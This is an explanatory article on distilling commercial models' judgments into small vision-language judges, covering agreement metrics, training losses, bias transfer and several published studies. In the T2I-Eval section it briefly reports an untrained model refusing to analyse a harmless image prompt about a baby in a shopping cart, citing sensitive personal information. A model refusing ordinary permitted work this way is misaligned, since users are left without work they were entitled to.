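# Distilling a proprietary model's judgments into a small vision-language judge: what transfers and what breaks

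## What a vision-language judge does and why developers train small ones

A vision-language judge is an AI model that takes an image and one or more answers about it and rates the answers. Some judges rate generated images instead. Developers use judges to compare models, choose training examples, and check more outputs than human raters could handle.

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample of the data used to train an open judge of the same name. The sample contains a photograph of a small train in a park, the question "What are the specifics visible in the image?" and two answers. Answer A describes a train with six cars and some potted plants nearby. Answer B mentions the same plants and park but gives the train four red cars. The verdict is for B because the train has four cars, and the written reasons also describe B as clearer and less repetitive.

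A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. The judge and the models that wrote the two answers are all vision-language models. A judge is a model that scores or compares other models' outputs. The criterion is the quality that the prompt asks the judge to assess. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that judge answers about charts, uses factual correctness, informativeness and relevance, plus an overall setting that mixes several qualities. The rationale is the written explanation that comes with the verdict, in this case about ninety words on cars, plants and repetition. A reader can check the rationale against the picture, but the verdict may not have come from it.

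Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, which here are judgments. The teacher is the stronger model, usually a commercial one, whose judgments serve as training labels. The student is the small model that learns to reproduce them, and the base model is the student before this extra training, called fine-tuning. For LLaVA-Critic, the teacher was mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the base model was LLaVA-OneVision, in versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size).

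The train example is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates a single answer on a fixed scale. Xiong and colleagues also print a pointwise judgment of answer B. It scores 85, and the rationale includes the criticism that the answer describes a stationary train as travelling. The pairwise judgment doesn't mention this mistake because answer A makes it too. A fault that both answers share doesn't help decide which is better, but a pointwise judge has to account for it in the score. A pointwise judge also has to apply the scale consistently, so that an 85 means the same thing each time. In either format, the prompt may include a reference answer for the judge to check against.

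### Measuring agreement

Developers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters (human agreement) or the teacher (teacher agreement). A student can score well on teacher agreement and badly on human agreement, because it may have learned the teacher's mistakes.

The same few measures apply to both. In the table below, which uses invented data, people and two judges score one answer (A) to each of five image questions from 1 to 10. People and judge Y also compare A with a rival answer, B.

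| Item | Human score | Judge X's score | Judge Y's score | Human choice | Judge Y's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | B | B |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | tie | A |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | A | B |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | A | A |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | A | A |

**Accuracy** is the share of comparisons on which the judge makes the same choice as people. Judge Y matches on items 1, 4 and 5, so its accuracy with ties is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Accuracy without ties leaves out item 2, where people saw no winner, so it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A random guess is right a third of the time with three options and half the time with two, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether it includes ties.

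**Error distance**, also called mean absolute error, is the average gap between the judge's score and the human score, regardless of which is higher. Judge Y is off by one point on two of the five items, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. Judge X is off by two points on every item, which gives 2.0. Half a point is a large error on a scale of 1 to 5 but negligible on a scale of 0 to 100.

**Pearson correlation** measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line:

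$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The human scores average 5, with deviations from that average of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Judge Y's scores also average 5, with deviations of −3, 0, −1, 1 and 3. The products of the paired deviations add up to 19, and the denominator is 20, so r = 19/20 = 0.95.

**Spearman correlation** does the same with ranks instead of scores. Judge Y swaps items 2 and 3, so two ranks are each off by one. When no ranks are tied, the formula simplifies to $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of items. Here the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

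**Kendall correlation** compares how a judge and people order each pair of items. Five items make ten pairs. Judge Y orders nine of them as people do and reverses one, so its correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. A variant called tau-b corrects for tied scores.

One swap lowered judge Y's Pearson correlation by 0.05, its Spearman correlation by 0.10 and its Kendall correlation by 0.20. A judge with a Kendall correlation of 0.55 is therefore not equal in quality to one with a Pearson correlation of 0.55.

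Judge X gets 1.00 on all three correlations and ranks the five answers perfectly, but every one of its scores is wrong. This does no harm if someone only wants the best of the five answers. It is a serious fault if they accept every answer that scores 7 or more, because judge X accepts three of the five and people would accept one.

Real judges inflate scores like this, but less evenly. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), a Gemini 3 judge scores every model 0.36 to 1.08 points above the human average. Uneven inflation can also make the ranking wrong, because a model inflated by 1.08 points can overtake one inflated by 0.36 that people scored up to 0.72 points higher. It seems safest to report both kinds of measure. *Judge Anything* (2025) does this for scored answers, reporting agreement, Pearson and Spearman correlation, and mean absolute error.

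Plain agreement also counts matches that happen by chance. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a Gemini judge and human annotators gave the same correct-or-incorrect verdict on 70.8% of outputs. Both marked between 50 and 60% of outputs correct, so random verdicts at those rates would have matched about half the time. Scott's pi, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, is 0.41 for the same verdicts.

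### From a 2024 benchmark to current judges

Researchers were already using text models to judge text when *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test whether the approach also worked with images. The researchers collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including captions, mathematics, charts and infographics. Six models wrote about 17,000 answers, which the researchers split into three non-overlapping groups for scoring from 1 to 5, pairwise comparison with ties allowed, and ranking a whole batch. Six of the paper's authors independently supplied the human judgments, and eleven models then acted as judges.

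OpenAI's GPT-4V performed best. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.490 with the human scores, and its accuracy on pairwise comparisons was 0.636 with ties and 0.773 without. The correlation for Google's Gemini was only 0.304, mainly because it gave nearly everything a score close to 4. GPT-4V's correlation varied widely between datasets and was 0.645 on charts but 0.185 on a web-navigation dataset.

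Chen and colleagues also showed annotators GPT-4V's verdicts and asked whether they agreed, yes or no. On ten of the datasets, people agreed with 79.3% of its pairwise verdicts, but GPT-4V had matched the independent human choice only 68.3% of the time with ties allowed. People apparently accept a verdict more readily than they would reach it themselves, so yes-or-no agreement is a more lenient test.

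Open judges trained on commercial models' labels appeared in the same year. Prometheus-Vision, which Chen and colleagues cite, scores answers against user-written criteria. LLaVA-Critic came later and supports both answer formats.

Commercial judges have improved a lot since GPT-4V. In *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), ten raters with professional art backgrounds ranked twelve pieces of pixel art on each of 100 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored each piece separately from 0 to 100. Within a task, the judge's ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.557 with the raters' combined ranking. To compare this with how well the raters agree with each other, Hong and colleagues held out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the judge with the average of the other nine. The raters' correlations ranged from 0.465 to 0.649, and the judge's was 0.554, higher than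 those of three of the ten raters.

Averaged over all 100 tasks, the judge's ranking of the twelve competing model configurations had a Spearman correlation of 0.958 with the human ranking. Errors on single pictures largely cancel in an average, so the same verdicts can be good enough for a leaderboard but unreliable for any one picture.

Judges do worse on harder material. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested them on 4,000 pairs of outputs from tasks ranging from image generation and editing to visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro picked the output humans preferred 74 to 80% of the time, depending on the task, compared with more than 90% for people. The way the pairs were selected widens that gap. For three of the four tasks, the researchers removed pairs on which nine judge models almost all agreed and pairs on which human annotators strongly disagreed.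 The remaining pairs are clear to people but difficult for models, so the figures probably understate how well these judges do on ordinary material.

Narrow questions raise agreement between the judge and human raters. In *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each generated image, and Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority of five annotators on 85.3% of the questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement on its pass-or-fail questions. The comparison is loose because the images and raters differ between studies.

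### The case for a small judge

Developers train small judges, even though commercial ones are better, partly because using a judge to train a model takes so many calls. One pass over the PixelBench artworks takes 1,200 calls to GPT-6 Astra, which is affordable. But when Xiong and colleagues use their judge to improve a model, the model writes K answers to each question and the judge compares every answer with every other in both orders, which makes K × (K − 1) judgments per question. Five answers to each of 10,000 questions come to 200,000 judgments, and the whole procedure repeats after each round of training. A commercial provider bills for every judgment. Laskar and colleagues, by contrast, ran 13 open judges of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip.

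Laskar and colleagues point out that organisations may refuse to share proprietary data with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A chart of unpublished sales figures is an obvious example. This is a reason to use an open model, though not by itself a small one. Size matters because the open models that judge about as well as proprietary ones often have 70 to 400 billion parameters, and many firms lack the hardware to run them.

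Speed is another reason to train small judges, though the evidence is indirect. Current models tend to reason at length before they answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 4,000 reasoning tokens (fragments of words) per task across 25 models answering questions about images and videos. A small judge that writes a ninety-word rationale without reasoning first has far less text to generate.

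Evaluations that use a proprietary judge can also become impossible to rerun. Once OpenAI shuts a model down, its standard API no longer accepts requests for it, so anyone who used that model through OpenAI's own service can't repeat their evaluation. According to the website Private DevOps, six dated model versions will leave the API on December 11, 2026, including the original GPT-5 from August 2025. GPT-5 is among the judges that Hu and colleagues tested, with an average accuracy of 72.2%.

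A model can also change while its name stays the same. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest", a name that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. A developer who used "chat-latest" as a judge in September and again in November would not know whether a shift in scores came from the product or from the judge. A student model's parameters stay the same because the developer keeps them on their own disk.

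Without special training, small models are mostly poor judges. On Hu and colleagues' pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was right 50.9% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 50.7%, which is about chance. Training can improve this a great deal. *MJ1* (2026) starts from a Qwen model that activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts, raised its score on Hu and colleagues' test from 58.5% to 77.0%, above Gemini 3 Pro.

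The choice of teacher also matters. GPT-4o, the main teacher of LLaVA-Critic and a common source of labels, averages 59.7% on the same pairs, so a student that copied its judgments perfectly would get the same score.

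## How the teacher's judgments become training data and a loss

A developer first needs images, questions and answers for the teacher to judge. The images and questions should resemble those the student will meet later, and the answers have to vary in quality, because a student trained only on good answers can't learn what deserves a low score. Most developers collect answers from several models of different strength, as Xiong and colleagues did. For *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead took image questions that already had a good answer and had a vision-language model rewrite the answer with an error in it, such as an object that isn't in the picture or a wrong calculation. The original is then the better answer by construction, even if it isn't perfect, so no teacher has to compare the two. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted, though.

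The next step is to prompt the teacher with the image, the question, the answer or answers, the criterion, the scale and the output format. The criteria have to stay the same across examples. *MIRA* (2026), a method for scoring text records, first lets a strong model judge freely. This is a good way to discover criteria, but the model produces a different set for each record. *MIRA* therefore settles on a fixed list and prompts the teacher again before any student trains on the scores.

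Developers also have to decide what information to give the teacher. If the teacher is told which answer people preferred, it can write a rationale that relies on that information, and the student, which won't have it, can't reproduce the reasoning. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore hides the preference from the teacher, samples its judgments, and discards unsuitable ones without editing the rest. To generate their rationales, Pi and colleagues instead gave a text-only reasoning model a description of the image and a hint about the right answer, then had another model delete every mention of the hint. This yields a rationale for every example, but some will be justifications that nobody could have used to reach the verdict.

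The teacher replies in prose, so a program has to extract the verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in order of priority and records "Undefined" when none fits, which is safer than guessing. It also reports that with a limit of ten output tokens, models that always reason first run out of tokens before they reach a verdict.

A verdict that parses correctly can still contradict its explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check that the two agree. A "true" verdict passes only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion, while a score passes if it is a reasonable summary of the explanation. This check catches a score of 3 attached to a glowing explanation, but it can't detect a wrong verdict that agrees with its explanation.

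Finally, the developer balances the set. For pairwise data, this means shuffling the order of the answers so that the student doesn't learn that answer A is usually best, a step Pi and colleagues found essential. For pointwise data, it means correcting for a teacher that gives nearly everything the same high score.

### The loss

Fine-tuning then trains the student to continue the prompt the way the teacher did. The prompt is only input. The loss covers the tokens of the rationale and the verdict, and in the form that *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives for vision-language models it is

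$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the input, y₁ to y_T are the teacher's tokens, and p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to each one given everything before it. This is called cross-entropy. It is zero if the student predicts every token with certainty.

The ninety-word rationale about the train is about 120 tokens long. If the score takes one more token, it gets 1/121 of the weight in the average, or 0.8%. Suppose the student raises its probability for the teacher's score from 50% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.11, but the averaged loss falls by only 0.005. The student could get the same reduction by raising its probability for each token of the rationale from, for instance, 50% to 50.2%. The averaged loss can therefore fall while the student mostly learns to write like the teacher rather than score like it.

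The score can influence training more than its 1/121 weight suggests, because predictable words soon add almost nothing to the loss, while a score that the student keeps getting wrong still adds a lot. The imbalance remains, though, and summing the loss instead of averaging it doesn't help, because the score is still one term among 121. Datasets that mix examples with and without rationales have the reverse problem. If the developer averages the loss within each example, the single token in a score-only example gets 121 times the weight of a score token that follows a 120-token rationale.

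Cross-entropy also doesn't account for how far a wrong score is from the teacher's. *T2I-Eval-R1* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the teacher's score is 7, the loss penalises an 8 as heavily as a 3.

### What imitation keeps and what it removes

A student that imitates perfectly doesn't end up identical to its teacher. Write the teacher's score for an input x as

$$t = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

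Here q is the quality that careful people would find, b is the teacher's systematic bias (say, an extra point for long answers), and ε is random noise that changes from one call to the next and averages zero for any given input. A student f that minimises squared error minimises

$$E[(f-t)^2] = E[(f-q-b)^2] - 2E[(f-q-b)\,\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon^2]$$

The middle term is zero because f, q and b depend only on x and the noise averages zero at every x. The last term doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing the loss means minimizing the first term, which is smallest when f = q + b. The student therefore learns the teacher's full bias but not its noise.

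Suppose an answer's true quality is 6, and the teacher, which inflates scores by one point on average, gives it 6, 7 or 8 equally often. The student converges to the mean, 7. Its squared error against true quality is 1, while a single call to the teacher has an average squared error of (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1.67. So a student can agree with people better than its teacher does, even though it learned only from the teacher's labels. But more labels of the same kind will never bring the student's score from 7 to 6.

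A teacher usually labels each answer once, so the noise has to average out across similar answers, which fails if the student memorises individual labels. Noise near the end of a scale also has a nonzero average, because a flawless answer on a ten-point scale can only lose points by accident. That average loss becomes part of b. A constant bias, like judge X's two extra points, doesn't change correlations with human scores, so the damaging biases are those that vary from answer to answer, such as a bonus for length.

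With cross-entropy, the student learns a probability for every possible score, and the loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often the teacher would give each score. The probabilities therefore still include the teacher's noise, and the student's final score depends on how the developer converts them to a single number. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) notes that, for text judges, standard decoding approximates the most likely score, whereas the probability-weighted average minimizes squared error. If a teacher gives some answer a 2 in 30% of calls, a 3 in 30% and a 5 in 40%, the most likely score is 5, but only the average, 3.5, corresponds to q + b.

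In pairwise comparison, taking the most likely label can make a bias worse. Suppose two answers are equally good and the teacher picks the first one 60% of the time. A student that has learned this probability exactly and always outputs the more likely verdict will pick the first one every time. The same effect improves accuracy on pairs where the teacher is usually right. If the teacher judges a pair correctly in 60% of calls, this student will always judge it correctly.

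Students that write a rationale before the verdict reintroduce some noise, since each run may produce different reasons. Pi and colleagues ran their 7-billion-parameter judge ten times per question and took the majority verdict. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.5% on VL-RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers about images, with a known preference for each pair. Majority voting can't remove a bias present in every run.

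All of this assumes that the student can represent q + b. A small model often can't, so it converges to the closest approximation it can manage and drops whatever is hard to compute. If counting train cars is hard and measuring an answer's length is easy, the student will keep the teacher's bonus for length but lose much of the teacher's ability to count. It can even acquire a bias the teacher never had. If the accurate answers in the training data happen to be longer, length predicts the teacher's score, and a student that can't count will learn to score by length.

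### T2I-Eval: a distilled judge of generated images

Tu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested several of these choices separately in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*. Their dataset, T2I-Eval, contains GPT-4o's judgments of generated images, and their main student was MiniCPM-V-2.6, an open model of about 7 billion parameters. Both models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because they removed one part of the training at a time.

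Before any fine-tuning, MiniCPM judged images about as well as GPT-4o if GPT-4o first listed what to check. It did much worse when it had to write the list itself. It sometimes repeated itself or left out required parts. It also refused to analyse the prompt "A baby girl standing in a shopping cart holding an umbrella", citing sensitive personal information.

For training, Tu and colleagues took 9,000 prompts from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and had GPT-4o write 5,000 more. Three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion drew each prompt, and the researchers kept one picture at random, with the oldest version supplying half of them. This gave about 14,000 prompt-image pairs of mixed quality, which GPT-4o judged in three steps:

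1. It reads the prompt, for example "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car", lists the objects, attributes and relations, and turns them into questions.
2. It describes the image and answers each question from the image.
3. It compares the answers with the prompt, explains any mismatch, and scores each question and the whole image from 0 to 10.

Answering comes before comparing because a model already given the information that the cat should be black may answer "black" without using the image. Merging these last two steps lowered GPT-4o's own Spearman correlation with human judgments on 150 test images from 0.505 to 0.404.

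GPT-4o gave 42.8% of the images a 9, and more than 70% of its scores on individual questions about attributes such as colour or number were 10. A student model can do well on such labels by predicting 9 when it is uncertain. Tu and colleagues therefore repeated examples with rare scores and dropped some with common ones. They also repeated the whole-image tasks, because there were about eight individual questions for every image.

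Balancing changes the score distribution the student learns. Suppose GPT-4o would give an ambiguous picture a 9 twice as often as a 4, and balancing makes 4s ten times as common relative to 9s. A student trained with cross-entropy will then assign the 4 five times the probability of the 9. It matches GPT-4o less closely and may score that picture too low, but it can no longer achieve a low loss by defaulting to one common score.

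To deal with the token imbalance, the researchers split every judgment into six training tasks. In two of them, the explanation is moved into the input and the model predicts only the score, so the explanation's tokens no longer outweigh the score token in the loss. After balancing, there were 436,736 examples, and one pass over them took 3,400 steps on four A100 chips.

Three people scored the test set's 301 prompt-image pairs using the same three steps. The table gives Spearman correlations with each person's scores and with their average. VIEScore is an older method in which the judge gives a score without the decomposition.

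| Judge | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM, trained on decomposed judgments | 0.533 | 0.595 | 0.554 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4o, decomposed | 0.544 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o, VIEScore | 0.552 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.555 |
| MiniCPM, trained on VIEScore judgments | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.489 | 0.510 |
| MiniCPM, VIEScore, untrained | 0.283 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.294 |

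The student's average correlation was 0.024 higher than its teacher's, a relative gain of 4%, but it trailed both versions of GPT-4o on person 1. With 301 images, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.04. Some of that error cancels because both judges scored the same images, but nearly all of it would have to cancel for a lead of 0.024 to mean much. It seems fairer to say that the student matched its teacher. Averaging out the noise in GPT-4o's scores could explain how it did so, though nobody measured that noise. Averaging alone is not enough, because the student that learned from VIEScore judgments stayed below GPT-4o with VIEScore, at 0.510 against 0.555.

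Removing parts of the training had much larger effects:

| Training | Spearman correlation | Relative gain of the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.580 | |
| All questions answered in one reply | 0.392 | 48% |
| Explanation and score in one output | 0.482 | 20% |
| No balancing | 0.477 | 22% |

Tu and colleagues describe the first gain as "over 50%". That follows from the 0.594 their appendix gives for the full method, but not from 0.580. These two figures differ by more than half of the student's lead over GPT-4o, which is another reason not to rely on that lead.

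The drop to 0.482 is the most direct evidence here that the token imbalance matters in practice. The balancing result is harder to interpret because the researchers turned off score balancing and task balancing at the same time.

### Labels, rationales and the order of the two

The cleanest comparison of training targets comes from text-only judges. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 100,000 examples with scores and rationales from GPT-4, and averaged its Pearson correlations over four test sets:

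| Training target | Loss on the score | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Cross-entropy | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's rationale, then score | Cross-entropy | 0.557 |
| Score only | Squared error | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's rationale, then score | Cross-entropy plus squared error | 0.556 |
| Student's own rationale, then score | Cross-entropy plus squared error | 0.650 |

The students trained with squared error output the probability-weighted average. Changing the loss helped about twice as much as adding rationales. Rationales gave no benefit on the test set most like the training data, where the student trained only on scores did slightly better (0.890 against 0.872). They helped on other test sets, most of all on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, where the correlation rose from 0.279 to 0.480.

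GPT-4's rationales cancelled out the benefit of the better loss, which Chiang and colleagues traced to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the student predicts each score from GPT-4's rationale, but in use it has to rely on its own. On the training examples themselves, its root-mean-square error was 0.12 points after GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 after its own, because it had learned to extract scores from GPT-4's prose. The remedy is a second round, in which a fresh copy of the base model is trained on new rationales written by this student, paired with GPT-4's scores instead of the student's. The error is then 0.45 with either set of rationales. The remedy depends on the loss, since with plain cross-entropy the second round lowered the correlation to 0.521.

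Some early judges put the score first. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reproduces prompts that ask for the score on the first line and an explanation below it. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) objects that once a model has given a score, it will probably write an explanation to match. Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score can't have influenced it. Putting the score first does save computation, because the developer can stop the student after one token instead of 121. In LLaVA-Critic, the evaluation prompt determines the order.

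### Score heads

A judge doesn't have to write its verdict. Developers can replace the layer that outputs words with a small network, called a head, that outputs one number r for each answer. They train it on pairs with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The numbers rank answers but have no fixed meaning, so any cut-off score needs separate calibration.

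*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares scoring heads with judges that write text, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 200,000 or so preference pairs. The preferences came partly from GPT-4V and partly from people, so the results reflect differences in training method more than pure distillation. GPT-4o wrote the rationales. The figures are average accuracies in percent on two benchmarks.

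| Student's output | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number from a head | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Written critique, then number from a head | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Verdict only | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Long rationale, then verdict | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 82.2 | 71.4 |

The head is best on VL-RewardBench but near the bottom on the other benchmark, mainly because of two categories. It scored 42.9% on safety and bias, against 99.6% for the last judge in the table, and 49.3% against 79.6% on coding. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the writing judges lead there because of the base model's existing knowledge, and that more training data of this kind would close the gap. Long rationales without reinforcement learning look like a poor choice on VL-RewardBench, where they scored nine points below the bare verdict.

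Scoring heads have remained competitive since then. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) scores several answers in one pass with a 4-billion-parameter model, which has the highest average of the open judges in its comparison over six benchmarks, ahead of larger models that write out their verdicts. However, a head outputs a score without a reason. The MIRA students write a score and a short rationale for each criterion, partly so that people can check them.

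### Using the teacher's probabilities

A written label doesn't show how sure the teacher was, so a "yes" with a probability of 55% looks the same as one with 99%. If the developer can see the probabilities, the student can learn to match them. Otherwise, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the target puts all its weight on the token the teacher happened to write, and distillation reduces to the ordinary fine-tuning described above. This is usual with proprietary teachers because, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes, many of their interfaces don't expose the probabilities.

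Some commercial interfaces expose part of the teacher's token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses one that returns at most the 20 most likely tokens. To turn a yes-or-no verdict into a graded score, the paper adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". Twenty tokens should usually cover a scale from 1 to 10, but they can't cover one from 0 to 100. *Logits-Based Finetuning* (2025) builds training targets by combining the correct label with the teacher's top few probabilities, preserving their proportions.

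If the teacher reasons before scoring, the probabilities at the score position reflect its confidence after one particular rationale, which may already have determined the score. To measure how much the score varies, a developer has to call the teacher several times and count how often it gives each score. This works with any interface but multiplies the cost.

### Reinforcement learning with the teacher's label as the reward

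Reinforcement learning does not use the teacher's prose. The student writes its own rationale and verdict, and a program compares the verdict with the teacher's label to set the reward. In the common method, group relative policy optimisation, the student produces several outputs for the same input, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward applies to the whole output, so the 120 other tokens no longer reduce the score's weight in training.

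Ma and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o's scores from T2I-Eval, with 36,000 examples and no teacher rationales. Their reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{2\,|s - s_{\text{ref}}|}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where s is the student's score and s_ref the teacher's. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a teacher score of 7, an 8 earns 0.8 and a 3 earns 0.2. A binary reward, which pays 1 for an exact match, gives both of them nothing. If all eight outputs in a group miss, a binary reward can't tell them apart and the student learns nothing from that input.

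An exact-match reward favours the teacher's most common score, while a reward that falls in proportion to the distance from the teacher's score favours the median. For the teacher that gave a 2 in 30% of calls, a 3 in 30% and a 5 in 40%, the most common score is 5 and the median is 3. Neither reward removes a systematic bias, because both also reward the student for matching the teacher's mistakes.

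On the T2I-Eval test set, the binary reward produced a Spearman correlation with human judgments of 0.473, and the graded reward produced 0.581. (A second table gives 0.587, but elsewhere the paper reports that figure for a version with extra training.) The graded result matches the 0.580 of the student that Tu and colleagues trained on full explanations. However, Ma and colleagues started from a newer base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the match doesn't prove that training on explanations is unnecessary. In 200 comparisons of the two students' explanations, people preferred those from Ma and colleagues' student in 40% of cases and those from the older student in 11%, and had no preference in the rest.

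*REAL* (2026) extends the idea by building a regression loss into the reinforcement learning itself. It argues that earlier judges trained with reinforcement learning ignored the order of the scores. Graded rewards help less in pairwise comparison. When Ma and colleagues also trained a student on human preferences between images, the graded reward raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 66.1%.

Imitating rationales before reinforcement learning is a separate choice, which Pi and colleagues tested at two model sizes. Their labels came from the planted errors, so the results concern the training method and not a teacher's verdicts. On VL-RewardBench, the 3-billion-parameter judge reached 69.4% with imitation alone, 70.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 72.2% with both in sequence. The 7-billion-parameter judge reached 70.3%, 72.7% and 75.5%. After learning to imitate long rationales, the students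 repeated themselves or never finished, and reinforcement learning stalled until the researchers gave zero reward to every output above a length limit. A limit of 1,024 worked best.

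## A complete example: a two-billion-parameter judge for charts

*Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) applies the simplest of these methods, ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's written judgments, to a model small enough for a cheap graphics card. The student, ChartJudge-2B, starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and judges chart captions and answers to questions about charts. The models are now old, but the paper reports where the student got worse as well as where it improved.

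### Training data and test design

The training charts come from *Chart-to-Text* (Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues, 2022), which has 34,811 charts from the statistics website Statista and 9,285 from the Pew Research Center, each with a written summary. Laskar and colleagues used the Statista charts for captioning. For the Pew charts, they had Gemini-1.5-Pro write a question for each summary to create question-answering examples. GPT-4V and Microsoft's small Phi-3 supplied the captions and answers, and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged them.

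This produced 9,725 judgments, split almost evenly between scores from 1 to 5 and pairwise comparisons. The researchers balanced the labels, with 1,000 examples of each score from 2 to 5 and 801 of score 1. In the comparisons, the first answer wins 1,500 times and the second 1,424 times, with 2,000 ties. Chart types are much less balanced, with 80% bar charts and only 29 scatter plots. Every label comes with an explanation, which follows the verdict in the prompts shown in the paper.

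To avoid rewarding the student for copying its teacher's mistakes, Laskar and colleagues changed the models at every stage:

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | Chart-to-Text | OpenCQA and VisText |
| Models that wrote the answers | GPT-4V, Phi-3 | Claude-3-Haiku, Gemini-1.0-Pro |
| Models that judged them | Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o, LLaVA-Critic-70B |

The test answers come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024).

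The datasets overlap more than their names suggest. *OpenCQA* (Kantharaj, Do and colleagues, 2022) has open-ended questions about charts selected from a set of 9,285 Pew charts. Chart-to-Text has the same number of Pew charts, and they are apparently the same ones. *VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023) uses data tables from the Statista part of Chart-to-Text, redrawn in new visual styles. Laskar and colleagues don't mention removing charts that appear in both training and testing. The student can't have memorised the test verdicts, because the answers are new, but the experiment tests transfer to new answers more than to new charts.

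The student learned from Gemini-1.5-Pro but was tested against two other judges. The researchers don't report how often the student agrees with Gemini-1.5-Pro on held-out examples, or how often Gemini-1.5-Pro agrees with the two reference judges. When the student disagrees with the reference judges, it may have learned its teacher's judgments badly, or learned them well from a teacher that also disagrees with the reference judges.

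### How much of the gain is format

In VisText, L1 captions describe elements of a chart's construction, such as its type, title and axes, while L2/L3 captions describe statistics and trends. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent and the error distance for scores on a 1-to-5 scale, both averaged over the two reference judges.

| Judge | OpenCQA accuracy | L1 accuracy | L2/L3 accuracy | OpenCQA error | L1 error | L2/L3 error |
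|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (base model) | 54.0 | 27.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| ChartJudge-2B | 61.7 | 64.6 | 52.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| XGen-MM (3.8B) | 71.6 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.9 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 79.5 | 79.1 | 77.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuning raised pairwise accuracy on all three sets, by 8, 37 and 49 points. It also raised format adherence, the share of replies in the required JSON layout, from 78.9% to 95.9%. These gains overlap because *Judging the Judges* (Laskar et al.) counts an unreadable reply as a wrong verdict in pairwise comparison and as an error of 5 in pointwise scoring, where a readable score can be off by at most 4.

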